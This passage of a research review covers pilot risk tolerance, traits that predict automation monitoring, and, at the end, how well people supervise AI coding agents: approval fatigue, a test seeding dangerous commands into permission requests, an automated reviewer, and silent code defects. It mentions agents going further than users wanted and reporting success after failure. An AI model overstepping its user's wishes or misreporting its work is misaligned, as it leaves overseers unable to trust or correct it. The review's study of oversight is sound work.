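Six years later, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2008), in *Risk tolerance and pilot involvement in hazardous events*, did find a link. They gave pilots 36 written descriptions of flights that varied in threat (what the pilot could lose) and opportunity (what the pilot could gain), and asked them to rate how likely they would be to make each flight. Pilots counted as risk-averse if their ratings fell sharply as the threat rose, and as more tolerant if their ratings rose with the opportunity.

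In the final study, 32 pilots completed this measure and flew a simulator into worsening weather. *Personal risk management in pilots* (Pauley, 2007), the doctoral thesis behind the article, reports that 18 diverted, 12 continued past the critical decision point and two crashed. Those who continued were less risk-averse than those who diverted. The study measured a choice in a simulator, and most pilots who made the riskier choice did not crash.

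This measure has an advantage over Hunter's games because it closely resembles the decision it is supposed to predict, but it separates tolerance from perception less well. A pilot who fails to recognise a threat in a written scenario will give ratings that barely reflect it, and so will look tolerant. The thesis found no relationship between the pilots' skill at judging weather risk and their decisions in the simulator, which makes this explanation less likely. But on a test of automatic associations, the pilots who diverted showed signs of seeing more danger in bad weather, so perception may still have mattered.

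The groups were also small, with 12 pilots in one and 18 in the other. A difference between groups of this size has to reach about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so studies this small tend to find either no effect or one that looks larger than it is.

The article also reports that pilots who were drawn to opportunity had been in more hazardous incidents. The thesis shows that this group consisted of two people, so the result is weak evidence against Hunter.

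### Airline pilots and hazardous attitudes

Ji, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Risk Perception and Hazardous Attitudes*, studied 257 pilots at China Southern Airlines. Four flight experts rated how safely the pilots behaved at work. More risk-tolerant pilots received lower ratings, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, position and flying time. The ratings do not rely on pilots' self-reports, but they do not measure accidents.

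The link was weaker among pilots who perceived more risk. This fits the chemical plant example, where the neutral supervisor's threshold for a shutdown was 1% and Lee's was 2%. If both believe the chance of a fault is 10%, both shut the plant down. Tolerance changes the decision only when the perceived risk falls between the two thresholds.

Ji and colleagues also measured hazardous attitudes, which are habits of thought that make pilots more likely to take needless risks. Examples include impulsiveness, a wish to seem tough, and a sense of invulnerability. Hunter describes a 1984 study in which pilots chose among five reasons for taking a risk in the air, and 43% chose the one that reflected invulnerability.

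In the Chinese data, hazardous attitudes fully accounted for the link between risk tolerance and lower ratings. Risk tolerance may make pilots less safe by encouraging these attitudes, but the attitudes could equally have made pilots more tolerant of risk, since the study measured everything at about the same time. The two questionnaires may also overlap, because someone who agrees that rules are for other people will probably accept risky flights.

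Data from aircraft recorders provide a partial check. *Risk Cognition Variables and Flight Exceedance Behaviors of Airline Transport Pilots* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) counted how often pilots exceeded the limits their airline monitors on each flight. In one year, 33 of the airline's 193 pilots had no exceedances, while about 30% had more than ten. Differences in the number of flights could explain some of this variation, but pilots with high rates in one period also tended to have high rates in another.

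The researchers could compare exceedances with questionnaire answers for 46 pilots, using questionnaires based on those of Hunter and of Ji and colleagues. Neither risk tolerance nor risk perception correlated significantly with exceedances, but hazardous attitudes did, at 0.40 for severe exceedances. With so few pilots, the true correlation for attitudes could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6, and the study would probably have missed a correlation of 0.25 for risk tolerance. The paper also describes the answer scale as running from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement, which would reverse the result for attitudes, but this is probably a mistake in the description.

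Wang and Zhang (2020), in *The effect of psychological risk elements on pilot flight operational performance*, report the same correlation with the same degrees of freedom, so their article is probably another account of the same pilots rather than independent confirmation. The 46 pilots also needed a clean accident record to be included, so the study, like Hunter's survey, left out some of the people most relevant to the question.

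### Australian studies of perception and attitude

Researchers at the University of New South Wales have repeatedly compared questionnaires with behaviour in a simulator. At first, their results supported Hunter. Drinkwater's *The link between attitude, risk perception, experience and behaviour* used a questionnaire, pilots' stated intentions and a simulated high-risk flight. Only risk perception, not attitude or experience, predicted how well pilots managed risk. The sample was fairly small and included no airline pilots. *Examining the Validity of Traditional Risky Flight Behavioral Measures* (Drinkwater and Molesworth, 2011) used several risky flying tasks instead of one and again found that only risk perception was a reliable predictor.

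Later results were less clear. Molesworth and Chang (2021), in *Predicting Pilots’ Risk-Taking Behaviour*, scored 32 simulated flights on minimum altitude, fuel, and the position and speed of the landing. Only two of 19 variables correlated significantly with riskier flying. One was a reaction-time test of whether pilots associated low flying with pleasant words. The other was perception of everyday risks, but pilots who rated these risks as higher unexpectedly flew more dangerously. If none of the 19 variables were really related to risky flying, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least two significant results would still be about 25%.

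*Understanding Risk-Taking Propensity* (Ebrahim, Molesworth and Molloy, 2023) found that pilots who scored as more willing to take risks flew higher, and therefore more safely, when they inspected a runway in a simulator. Scores for risk-taking and openness to experience together explained 64% of the differences between pilots. But the study had only 17 pilots and many scores to choose from, so a figure that high could easily be due to chance.

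Flight Safety Australia's *As you do* describes one possible explanation, that there are two kinds of risk-takers. "Impetuous" ones give little thought to the danger, while "calculative" ones accept it but take care to limit it. A single risk-tolerance score would group them together. The idea is plausible, and it would explain why someone might take up flying for the thrill and still keep well clear of the ground. But 17 pilots are too few to establish it.

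In a systematic review, Ebrahim, Molesworth and Molloy (2022) found 16 articles from 1985 to 2021 on individual predictors of risky flying. Only three measured behaviour in an aircraft or simulator, and the most common method was to ask pilots what they would do. No predictor, including risk perception, was reliable.

### How much does the situation matter?

Knecht and Frazier asked 30 pilots to draw routes across coloured risk maps and used the routes to measure their risk tolerance. The outcome was a stated choice on paper, so the study did not test whether tolerant pilots were less safe. But because each pilot drew six routes, differences between pilots can be compared with differences between situations.

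Pilots were fairly consistent in how much risk they accepted. Correlations between the highest risk they accepted on one route and the highest on another ranged from 0.40 to 0.84. The situation also had a large effect. On the riskiest map, 37% of pilots accepted at least a 1 in 800 chance of serious damage when fuel was at its normal price and they were in no hurry, compared with 76% when fuel cost twice as much and they were late.

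The pilots' confusion about the odds cannot easily explain the rise from 37% to 76%, because the map and its odds stayed the same. The instructions may have contributed, since someone asked to draw a second route under pressure may assume it should differ from the first. Even so, the result suggests that an employer could change how much risk people take by changing deadlines, without replacing anyone.

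The main studies of pilots line up as follows:

| Study | Pilots | Outcome | Result for risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | About 400 | Self-reported events | No significant link |
| Pauley and colleagues | 32 | Choice in a simulator | Those who continued were less risk-averse |
| Ji and colleagues | 257 | Expert ratings of behaviour | More tolerant pilots had lower ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | 46 | Recorded exceedances | No significant link |
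| Ebrahim and colleagues (2023) | 17 | Altitude in a simulator | Pilots with riskier scores flew higher |

Three of these studies assessed decisions or conduct. More risk-tolerant pilots did worse in two, but pilots with riskier scores flew more safely in the third, which was the smallest. The two studies that counted events found no significant link. Events depend heavily on luck, so a real but modest effect of risk tolerance could produce much of this pattern. The pattern might also be due to chance, because the studies are few and small and use different measures.

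### Accidents in other workplaces

Meta-analyses of workplace safety cover far more people, though they mostly concern broader traits. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) summarises an early one by Sharon Clarke and Ivan Robertson (2005), which found that extraversion was unrelated to accidents and that neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and negative emotion, was negligibly related to them.

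Christian and colleagues explain why links between personality and accidents should be weak. In their model, personality affects motivation and knowledge, these affect how safely people behave, and behaviour affects accidents. They expected risk-taking to be moderately related to behaviour and weakly related to accidents. For example, if risk-taking correlated at 0.2 with unsafe behaviour, unsafe behaviour correlated at 0.3 with accidents, and risk-taking was related to accidents only through unsafe behaviour, the correlation between risk-taking and accidents would be 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06.

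A correlation of just 0.06 between risk tolerance and accidents could mean that the more risk-tolerant half of a group has nearly twice as many accidents as the other half. If 4% of people have an accident, as in Hunter's sample, the rates could be about 5.2% and 2.8%. In a sample of 400, that is about ten accidents against six, a difference that chance could easily produce. A study would need around 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the link. Failure to find a clear link is therefore weak evidence that risk tolerance is harmless. The trait would still be a poor basis for rejecting job applicants, because almost 95% of the more tolerant half would have had no accident.

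Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015), in *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, had enough studies to examine narrower traits.

| Trait | Relationship with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Less unsafe behaviour; the most important of the broad traits |
| Conscientiousness | Less unsafe behaviour |
| Extraversion | More unsafe behaviour |
| Neuroticism | More unsafe behaviour |
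| Openness to experience | No relationship |
| Sensation seeking, a part of extraversion | More strongly related than extraversion as a whole |

Sensation seeking was the only narrow trait that was more strongly related to safety behaviour than the broad trait it belongs to, extraversion. This makes sense if other parts of extraversion, such as cheerfulness and confidence, don't affect safety or even improve it. The result is some of the better evidence that an appetite for risk matters at work, but it does not apply directly to risk tolerance, which is not the same as sensation seeking.

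Both meta-analyses also looked at safety climate, workers' shared view of how much their organisation values safety. Christian and colleagues found that safety climate measured for whole groups of workers had a stronger association with accidents and injuries than anything else they examined. Beus and colleagues found that perceptions of safety climate accounted for most of the explained variance in safety behaviour, although agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism made a substantial contribution of their own.

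Most of the *explained* variance may still be a small share of the total. For example, if climate and personality together explained 20% of the differences in behaviour, and climate accounted for 12 of those percentage points, 80% would remain unexplained. The association may also overstate climate's effect. Careful workers may see their employer as more committed to safety, and workers who have watched a colleague get hurt may see it as less so. Group averages reduce the first problem, since one person's outlook has little effect on them, but not the second.

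### From storms to silent faults

None of these studies of pilots separately measured whether anyone noticed an automated system failing. Ji and colleagues came closest, because they used ratings of airline pilots' non-technical skills, which normally include monitoring, but their published result is for safe behaviour as a whole. Wang and colleagues assigned each exceedance to the pilot who was operating the aircraft during take-off or landing, so we can learn little from their data about how well the other pilot was watching.

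A pilot approaching a storm usually knows it is there, has time to think and has something to gain by continuing, but a supervisor whose automation has failed silently may not know there is a decision to make. The Tempe safety driver, for example, had not seen the pedestrian and so could not weigh up whether to brake.

To deal with a silent fault, the supervisor must look in time, recognise the problem and be willing to act. The figures below are invented, for a case in which everyone notices the storm.

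| Situation | Looks in time | Recognises the problem | Acts | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, cautious pilot | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Storm, tolerant pilot | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Silent fault, cautious supervisor | 60% | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Silent fault, tolerant supervisor who checks as often | 60% | 80% | 75% | 36% |
| Silent fault, tolerant supervisor who checks less | 45% | 80% | 75% | 27% |

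The tolerant pilot does 20 percentage points worse than the cautious one in the storm. If tolerance affects only the willingness to act, the gap for a silent fault is about half as large, because many faults go unnoticed whatever the supervisor's attitude. If tolerance also makes people check less often, the gap is almost as large as in the storm. A simulated flight into bad weather cannot distinguish these cases, because the pilot does not have to search for the hazard. The same problem arises when applying the pilot results to drone operators, air traffic controllers or people in partly automated cars.

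## Which other traits and abilities predict good monitoring?

Supervisors differ in more than risk tolerance, and the evidence linking risk tolerance to accidents is weak. An employer could also consider how well applicants reason, how careful they are or how easily they get bored. The question matters to the US Air Force because more and more of its staff supervise drones and other automated systems. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, combined the correlations from earlier studies.

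### Abilities predict more than personality

Brady and colleagues separately analysed tasks in which people worked with help from automation and tasks in which they monitored for signals, as in a vigilance test. The table gives the main correlations with good performance.

| Trait or ability | Work with automation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability | 0.52 | – |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 |
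| Fluid intelligence | – | 0.40 |
| Attentional control | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Extraversion | Near zero | −0.15 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | Not significant |
| Task-focused coping | – | 0.34 |
| Avoidance coping | – | −0.33 |

Spatial ability is skill at picturing and rotating objects in the mind. Working memory holds information while a person uses it, and fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems. Attentional control is the ability to focus and shift attention, and people in these studies rated their own. Brady and colleagues at one point label the figures relating abilities to monitoring "multitasking", probably by mistake, because they later give different figures for multitasking.

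If scores follow bell curves, someone in the top half for fluid intelligence has about a 63% chance of being in the top half for monitoring. For conscientiousness (being careful, organised and self-disciplined), the chance is about 56%. The high figure for spatial ability may depend on the task, since it helps people search images and edit routes on a map. It might help someone less when supervising a chemical process.

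The personality figures for work with automation are also much less certain. Brady and colleagues say they are based on few studies, too few to test whether the type of task matters. The 95% confidence interval is 0.08 to 0.42 for conscientiousness and −0.44 to 0.36 for extraversion, so extraversion could still matter even though its average is near zero. Szalma and Taylor's *Individual Differences in Response to Automation* was the first study to relate all five broad personality traits to how people respond to automation. It was published only in 2011 and tested 161 students.

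Poor questionnaires may have hidden part of personality's effect. Many studies used very short questionnaires, some with only ten questions for all five traits, and random error in the answers shrinks correlations. If half the variation in conscientiousness scores were random error, a true correlation of 0.27 would appear as 0.19.

### Carefulness, worry and boredom

Conscientious people might monitor better because they keep trying when the task is dull. In *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue*, Grady, Cox and colleagues (2022) studied 374 people and found that tiredness harmed visual search less in the more conscientious ones. But conscientiousness had no significant effect in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an experiment on finding rare targets. Findings are also mixed on whether conscientious people's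 minds wander less, according to *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency*.

The evidence on neuroticism is somewhat more consistent. People who score high on it tend to have more lapses and more variable reaction times in simple tasks, perhaps because worries distract them. In *Comparing Types of Adaptive Automation Within a Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012), people controlled a simulated robot vehicle, and those higher in neuroticism were worse at detecting threats. Personality did not change how the different kinds of automation affected people, so neuroticism may harm detection generally rather than make people bad at using automation.

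Introverts seem to have a small advantage at monitoring. The visual search paper cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which introverts detected more signals than extraverts and their performance declined less over time. One theory is that introverts have a higher base level of arousal and need less stimulation to stay alert.

Coping styles predicted monitoring about as well as working memory did. Task-focused people try to solve the problem causing their stress, while avoidant people try to ignore it. Employers should be careful with this result, because the usual questionnaire measures coping in a particular task. If people fill it in afterwards, those who did badly may report that they gave up, and their answers would then be a result of the poor performance rather than its cause.

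The strangest figure is the correlation of +0.31 between boredom proneness and performance in work with automation. Taken literally, it means that people who get bored easily make better operators. Brady and colleagues explain the result by saying that boredom proneness is associated with attention, which is hard to maintain during long monitoring periods. But they also cite evidence that easily bored people have more failures of attention, so their explanation predicts a negative correlation.

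The positive sign may come from a reversed scale, for example if a study measured performance by errors or reaction time, where higher numbers are worse. It could also be real if easily bored people kept themselves busy and did more of the work by hand. An employer should not use the result until researchers know which explanation is right, because acting on the wrong one would mean hiring the less suitable applicants.

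### One trait can help with one duty and hurt another

Conscientiousness was positively correlated with monitoring but slightly negatively correlated with multitasking (−0.07), and the correlation with multitasking was negative in every study of it that Brady and colleagues found. Conscientious people may be reluctant to leave one task unfinished when another needs attention, a habit that is useful for watching a single display but less useful when several alarms go off at once.

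The overall effect depends on the job. Suppose a fraction m of a job's value comes from monitoring and the rest from multitasking. The correlation between conscientiousness and overall value is then roughly proportional to

0.19 × m − 0.07 × (1 − m)

which is positive when m is more than about 0.27. Conscientiousness would therefore help in most supervisory jobs, but it could be a slight disadvantage in one that consisted mainly of switching between urgent tasks.

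Conscientious people may also insist on doing things themselves when they should leave them to the machine. In support, Brady and colleagues cite Lin (2017), *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, a simulation study in which each person supervised several drones. They report that conscientious people relied less on automation under high workload and performed worse. Lin's own summary, however, is that more conscientious people performed better when demands were higher. The two accounts may refer to different measures, since Lin measured accuracy, reliance on automation and neglected tasks. *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives a sample of 101 students, too few to measure a modest correlation precisely.

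Extraversion can have mixed effects too. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Association of individual characteristics with teleoperation performance*, had people operate a robotic arm remotely. More extraverted participants performed the task better but less safely, with correlations of about 0.26 and 0.23. The task involved manual control, not supervision, but the result shows why an employer needs to decide what counts as good performance before choosing a personality test.

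### Who takes over successfully?

*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's abilities predict how well they take over from automation. In a driving simulator, 113 people read a moving text on a side screen for about six minutes while the car drove itself at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the reading stopped, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle. An alert told the driver to take control eight seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

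Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane, and the nearer one entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the alert. Drivers therefore had about five seconds to notice it. They could brake to a stop, merge between the two cars or wait for both to pass. Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision and 50 crashed.

The researchers also gave everyone nine tests of attention, coordination and thinking, and recorded their age and driving experience. A statistical model using five of the 15 resulting measures predicted the outcome best. The table shows the model's predictions for a driver who scores one standard deviation above average on one measure, assuming an average driver has a 56% chance of avoiding a collision.

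| Measure | What a high scorer does | Chance of avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial working memory | Repeats longer sequences of squares on a grid | 66% |
| Hand-eye coordination | Keeps a cursor closer to a moving ball | 64% |
| Driving experience | Drives more kilometres a year | 61% |
| Ignoring distractions | Identifies the direction of an arrow among others more accurately | 47% |
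| Stopping a response | Cancels a planned key press faster | 45% |

Working memory may help drivers keep track of several vehicles while they decide what to do. Consistent with this, drivers in the experiment who avoided a collision also remembered more of the surrounding traffic.

The last two rows are surprising because inhibitory control, the ability to ignore distractions and stop unwanted responses, sounds useful in an emergency. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that drivers with strong inhibitory control shut out the road while reading and then found it harder to switch back. They did not track the drivers' eyes, so they could not check this. If they are right, the same ability might help someone whose job is to watch the road, because the text would then be the distraction to ignore.

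The model correctly predicted the outcome for 71% of the drivers, compared with 56% for a rule that always predicted success. It would probably do worse with new drivers, because the researchers chose it from 32,767 combinations of measures using the same 113 people. A model using all 15 measures was right only 60% of the time. The researchers shuffled the data 10,000 times and never matched the chosen model's accuracy, but they shuffled only the five measures they had already selected, so this test does not account for the selection.

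The separate tests also give weak support. Only working memory and the speed of stopping a response differed significantly between the two groups of drivers, and neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If none of the 15 measures mattered and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least two significant results would still be about 17%. The case for working memory is stronger than the case against inhibitory control, because an earlier takeover experiment also found that working memory helped, at least when drivers had no other task, but found no link with inhibitory control.

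### Nuclear workers who rated themselves

Simulator studies test students and volunteers for an hour or two, but surveys can reach people who do safety-critical work. *The Predictors of Unsafe Behaviors among Nuclear Power Plant Workers* (Tao, Diao and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 177 commissioning workers at two new nuclear plants in China. These workers look for faults before a plant begins commercial operation, whereas control-room staff monitor it once it is running.

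| Worker's description of themselves | Correlation with errors | Correlation with rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | −0.27 | −0.32 |
| Agreeable | −0.19 | −0.36 |
| Neurotic | 0.30 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Open to experience | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Good at planning and organising | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| Positive about safety | −0.34 | −0.42 |

Workers who scored higher on openness reported fewer violations, even though one of the five openness questions was whether the worker "dares to take risks and break conventional rules". The other four were about imagination, curiosity, adventure and learning, so this is not a test of risk tolerance, but it is another reason not to assume that everyone who likes risk breaks safety rules.

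All the measures came from the same questionnaire, which may have inflated the correlations. A worker who wants to look good, even in an anonymous survey, will claim to be both careful and free of violations. Some questions also overlap. The planning and organising scale covers distractibility, and the error scale covers missing information through lack of concentration, so agreement between the answers is unsurprising.

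The published averages for errors and violations are also odd. Both are around 4 on a five-point scale from "never" to "always", which would mean workers admitted to breaking safety rules often. The paper may report these averages with the scale reversed. If the correlations were also calculated with the scale reversed, conscientious workers would in fact have reported more violations, but this seems unlikely given how well the other results fit together.

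### Can a questionnaire detect future complacency?

Researchers have also tried to directly measure attitudes to automation, such as trust in automated devices. Lin gave the people in the drone simulation one such measure, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale. Brady and colleagues could not estimate how personality relates to complacency because too few studies had measured comparable outcomes.

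A high score on such a scale is not by itself evidence of complacency, because a questionnaire about general attitudes doesn't measure how reliable the machine is or how serious a mistake would be. To validate the scale, researchers would need to show that high scorers check too rarely when a machine is unreliable or a mistake would be serious.

The perfect automation schema is a set of beliefs about how well machines work, and it has two parts. People with high expectations agree with statements such as "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance", which could lead them to check too little. People with all-or-none beliefs agree that a system that makes an error is broken, so they could abandon a useful machine after one mistake.

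Brady and colleagues found that high expectations were moderately related to trust, but all-or-none beliefs were not. A 2015 study by Merritt and colleagues had suggested that people with strong all-or-none beliefs trusted a machine more at first, then lost trust faster when it made errors. An average level of trust could hide such a change. The same group of researchers produced all the trust estimates, and none of them shows that either belief predicts whether people notice a fault.

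### What could selection gain?

If an employer hires the highest scorers on a test, the expected improvement in performance is

gain = correlation × average test score of the people hired

with both performance and test scores in standard deviations from the average applicant. On a bell curve, the top half of applicants score 0.80 standard deviations above average. Choosing the more conscientious half would therefore improve monitoring by 0.19 × 0.80, or about 0.15 standard deviations.

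| Share of applicants hired | Average test score | Gain from conscientiousness (0.19) | Gain from working memory (0.31) | Gain from fluid intelligence (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

To see what 0.15 means, suppose applicants would detect 75% of faults on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The more conscientious half would detect about 76.5%, or 15 more faults in every 1,000. Hiring from that half could be worthwhile if the test is cheap and a missed fault is very costly, but the new staff would still miss 235 faults in every 1,000. Reducing interruptions, which seemed to cause many of the missed callouts in the cockpit experiment, might help more.

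Combining several tests would predict monitoring somewhat better than using one. If conscientiousness and working memory were unrelated, the best combination of the two would correlate at about 0.36 with monitoring (the square root of 0.31² + 0.19²). Hiring the top half of applicants on that combination would raise average monitoring performance by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for working memory alone.

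Faking would reduce the gain from personality tests. Applicants can easily guess which answer an employer wants to a statement such as "I always try my best in my work", from the nuclear survey. Suppose that 100 people apply for 50 jobs, and that 20 of them, who are average in conscientiousness and monitoring, exaggerate enough to be sure of getting one. The gain then falls from 0.15 to about 0.12, and ten honest applicants miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got. A high score on a working memory test is much harder to fake.

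A test can also be unfair even when its scores are accurate. Video game experience correlated at 0.30 with performance in work with automation. But Lin found that differences between men and women in the drone simulation were no longer significant after allowing for gaming experience, so choosing people by how much they play could exclude women who would do just as well after some practice. Brady and colleagues add that researchers do not know why gamers perform better, and cite a meta-analysis in which training with video games did not improve cognitive ability. Screening out people who score high on neuroticism could similarly exclude many anxious people who monitor well.

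Selection also requires more qualified applicants than jobs. If ten licensed operators apply for eight jobs, choosing by conscientiousness gains only 0.07 standard deviations. Licensed operators have already passed difficult exams and training, so they probably differ less in ability than the students in most experiments. If their working memory varied half as much, choosing the top half would gain roughly half as much as the table suggests.

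Testing applicants on a sample of the job may work better than asking about their personality. In the experiment on rare targets, the best predictor of how well people found them was how well they found common targets, with a standardised weight of 0.60, while no other measure had a weight above 0.14. The two tasks were very similar, so this result probably overstates how well a short test could predict performance over years in a control room. Brady and colleagues recommend trying tests of monitoring and multitasking for selection, but note that little research has directly linked them to performance with autonomous systems.

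Some power plants already test operators before a shift. *Personality risk factors in assessing the reliability of the performance* (Zlokazova, Kachina and Kuznetsova, 2021) found that more impulsive operators at a hydropower station made more mistakes on a reaction test of this kind. The study included only 67 operators, and a reaction test does not measure whether someone will notice a slow fault that triggers no alarm. A test closer to real monitoring would have applicants supervise a simulated plant for several hours, with other work to do and a few unannounced faults. It would need many faults or many sessions, though, because an applicant who catches 75% of faults on average still has about a 10% chance of missing at least three out of five.

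## Do people supervise AI agents any better?

Researchers have begun to plant dangerous commands and faulty code to test whether people who supervise AI agents catch them. An agent is a program, usually built on the same kind of language model as a chatbot, that plans a task and carries it out in many steps. A coding agent, for example, can edit files and run commands on a company's computers, then test the result. The supervisor is usually the agent's user, who has other work to finish.

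### What does an agent's supervisor see?

A person supervising an AI agent may have to decide whether to approve a risky step, follow the record of plans, commands and reasoning the agent produces as it works, and check a final result that looks finished. Each of these tasks resembles one from earlier research.

| What the supervisor sees | What they have to judge | Earlier finding that should carry over |
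|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | Is this step safe, and do I want it? | People report fewer faults when faults are rare |
| A long record of actions | Did anything go wrong along the way? | People check reliable automation less when they have other tasks |
| Finished work | Does it do what I asked? | People who accept a recommendation understand the situation less well than people who choose for themselves |

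Supervising an AI agent differs from watching instruments mainly because the supervisor often doesn't know what a correct output would look like. A pilot assigned to fly at 35,000 feet knows what the altimeter should show. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that a long text or a piece of code often has no single correct version to compare it with. A broken altimeter can also mislead a pilot, but an agent can give a persuasive false account of its work, for instance by reporting success after a failure.

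The right answer to an approval request depends partly on the user's preferences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a user study of different ways to grant permission, distinguishes what a task requires from what the user wants to be asked about. For example, someone who tells an agent to book a ride to the airport may still want to confirm the booking.

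The amount of material is also a problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) argues that AI systems for detecting cyberattacks produce explanations faster than anyone can read them. It is a proposal without results, but it cites a 2023 report in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds, and considered 83% of them false alarms.

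Findings about lag and reaction time matter less here, because finished code and most approval requests can wait while the user thinks. If users still miss obvious dangers, lack of time doesn't explain it as it does for a driver on a motorway, unless users are in a hurry for their own reasons.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This differs from the vigilance decrement because the agent waits for an answer, so users can't overlook the request itself.

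Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because if 99% of requests were harmless, a perfect supervisor would approve 99%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look harder at plans. That may be true, but people can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one.

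A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, a second AI model that checks each action in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

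| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have made a poor backup for the automated reviewer. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. People seem to have had trouble recognising the same commands that the reviewer did.

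Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

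Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it is also unclear whether their sensitivity fell or their criterion became stricter. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early on. If that rate later fell to 0.5%, d′ would be 0.93 both times, and the testers would only have become more reluctant to refuse anything. If it stayed at 3%, d′ would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.24. A third possibility is that many testers had stopped reading the commands.

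As with the warehouse clerk's checks, reading every request may not be worth the time. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, reading a request takes ten seconds, and a careful reader stops 80% of the dangerous ones. Reading 1,000 requests takes about 2.8 hours, so it saves time only if recovering from a dangerous command takes more than about 3.5 hours on average. Recovering from the deletion of a customer database would take far longer than that, while replacing an overwritten scratch file would take far less time, but the user has to read the request to find out what it could damage.

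The 13.6% figure may understate how careful developers are, since the testers had no project of their own to protect. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were meant to be obvious, both of which may have raised the figure. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had chosen their own settings, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

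Anthropic had an interest in these results because it published them in an announcement that made automated review the default. In an earlier, more cautious post, it reported that the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic called switching to automated review "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand. The August test shows that the automated reviewer did better than paid testers who mostly clicked through, but it provides little evidence about how the reviewer compares with a careful expert.

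### Finished work that looks right

A developer who approves every step without much thought might still catch mistakes in the finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the remaining two. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

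In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had found the defect, so a manager who asked how sure they were would have learned very little.

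Most participants did check the code. The table follows the 71 tasks through the steps that usually led to a fix.

| Step reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

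Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common problem, in 25 tasks, was that participants did some checking but didn't check anything relevant. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks, participants had the evidence but misread it. The number of checks people make would therefore be a poor measure of their supervision.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so this doesn't show that slowing down would help everyone.

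Skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced. Experience with AI agents had no detectable link with success, but a study of 36 people would miss most correlations below about 0.3, so experience might still help or hurt a little.

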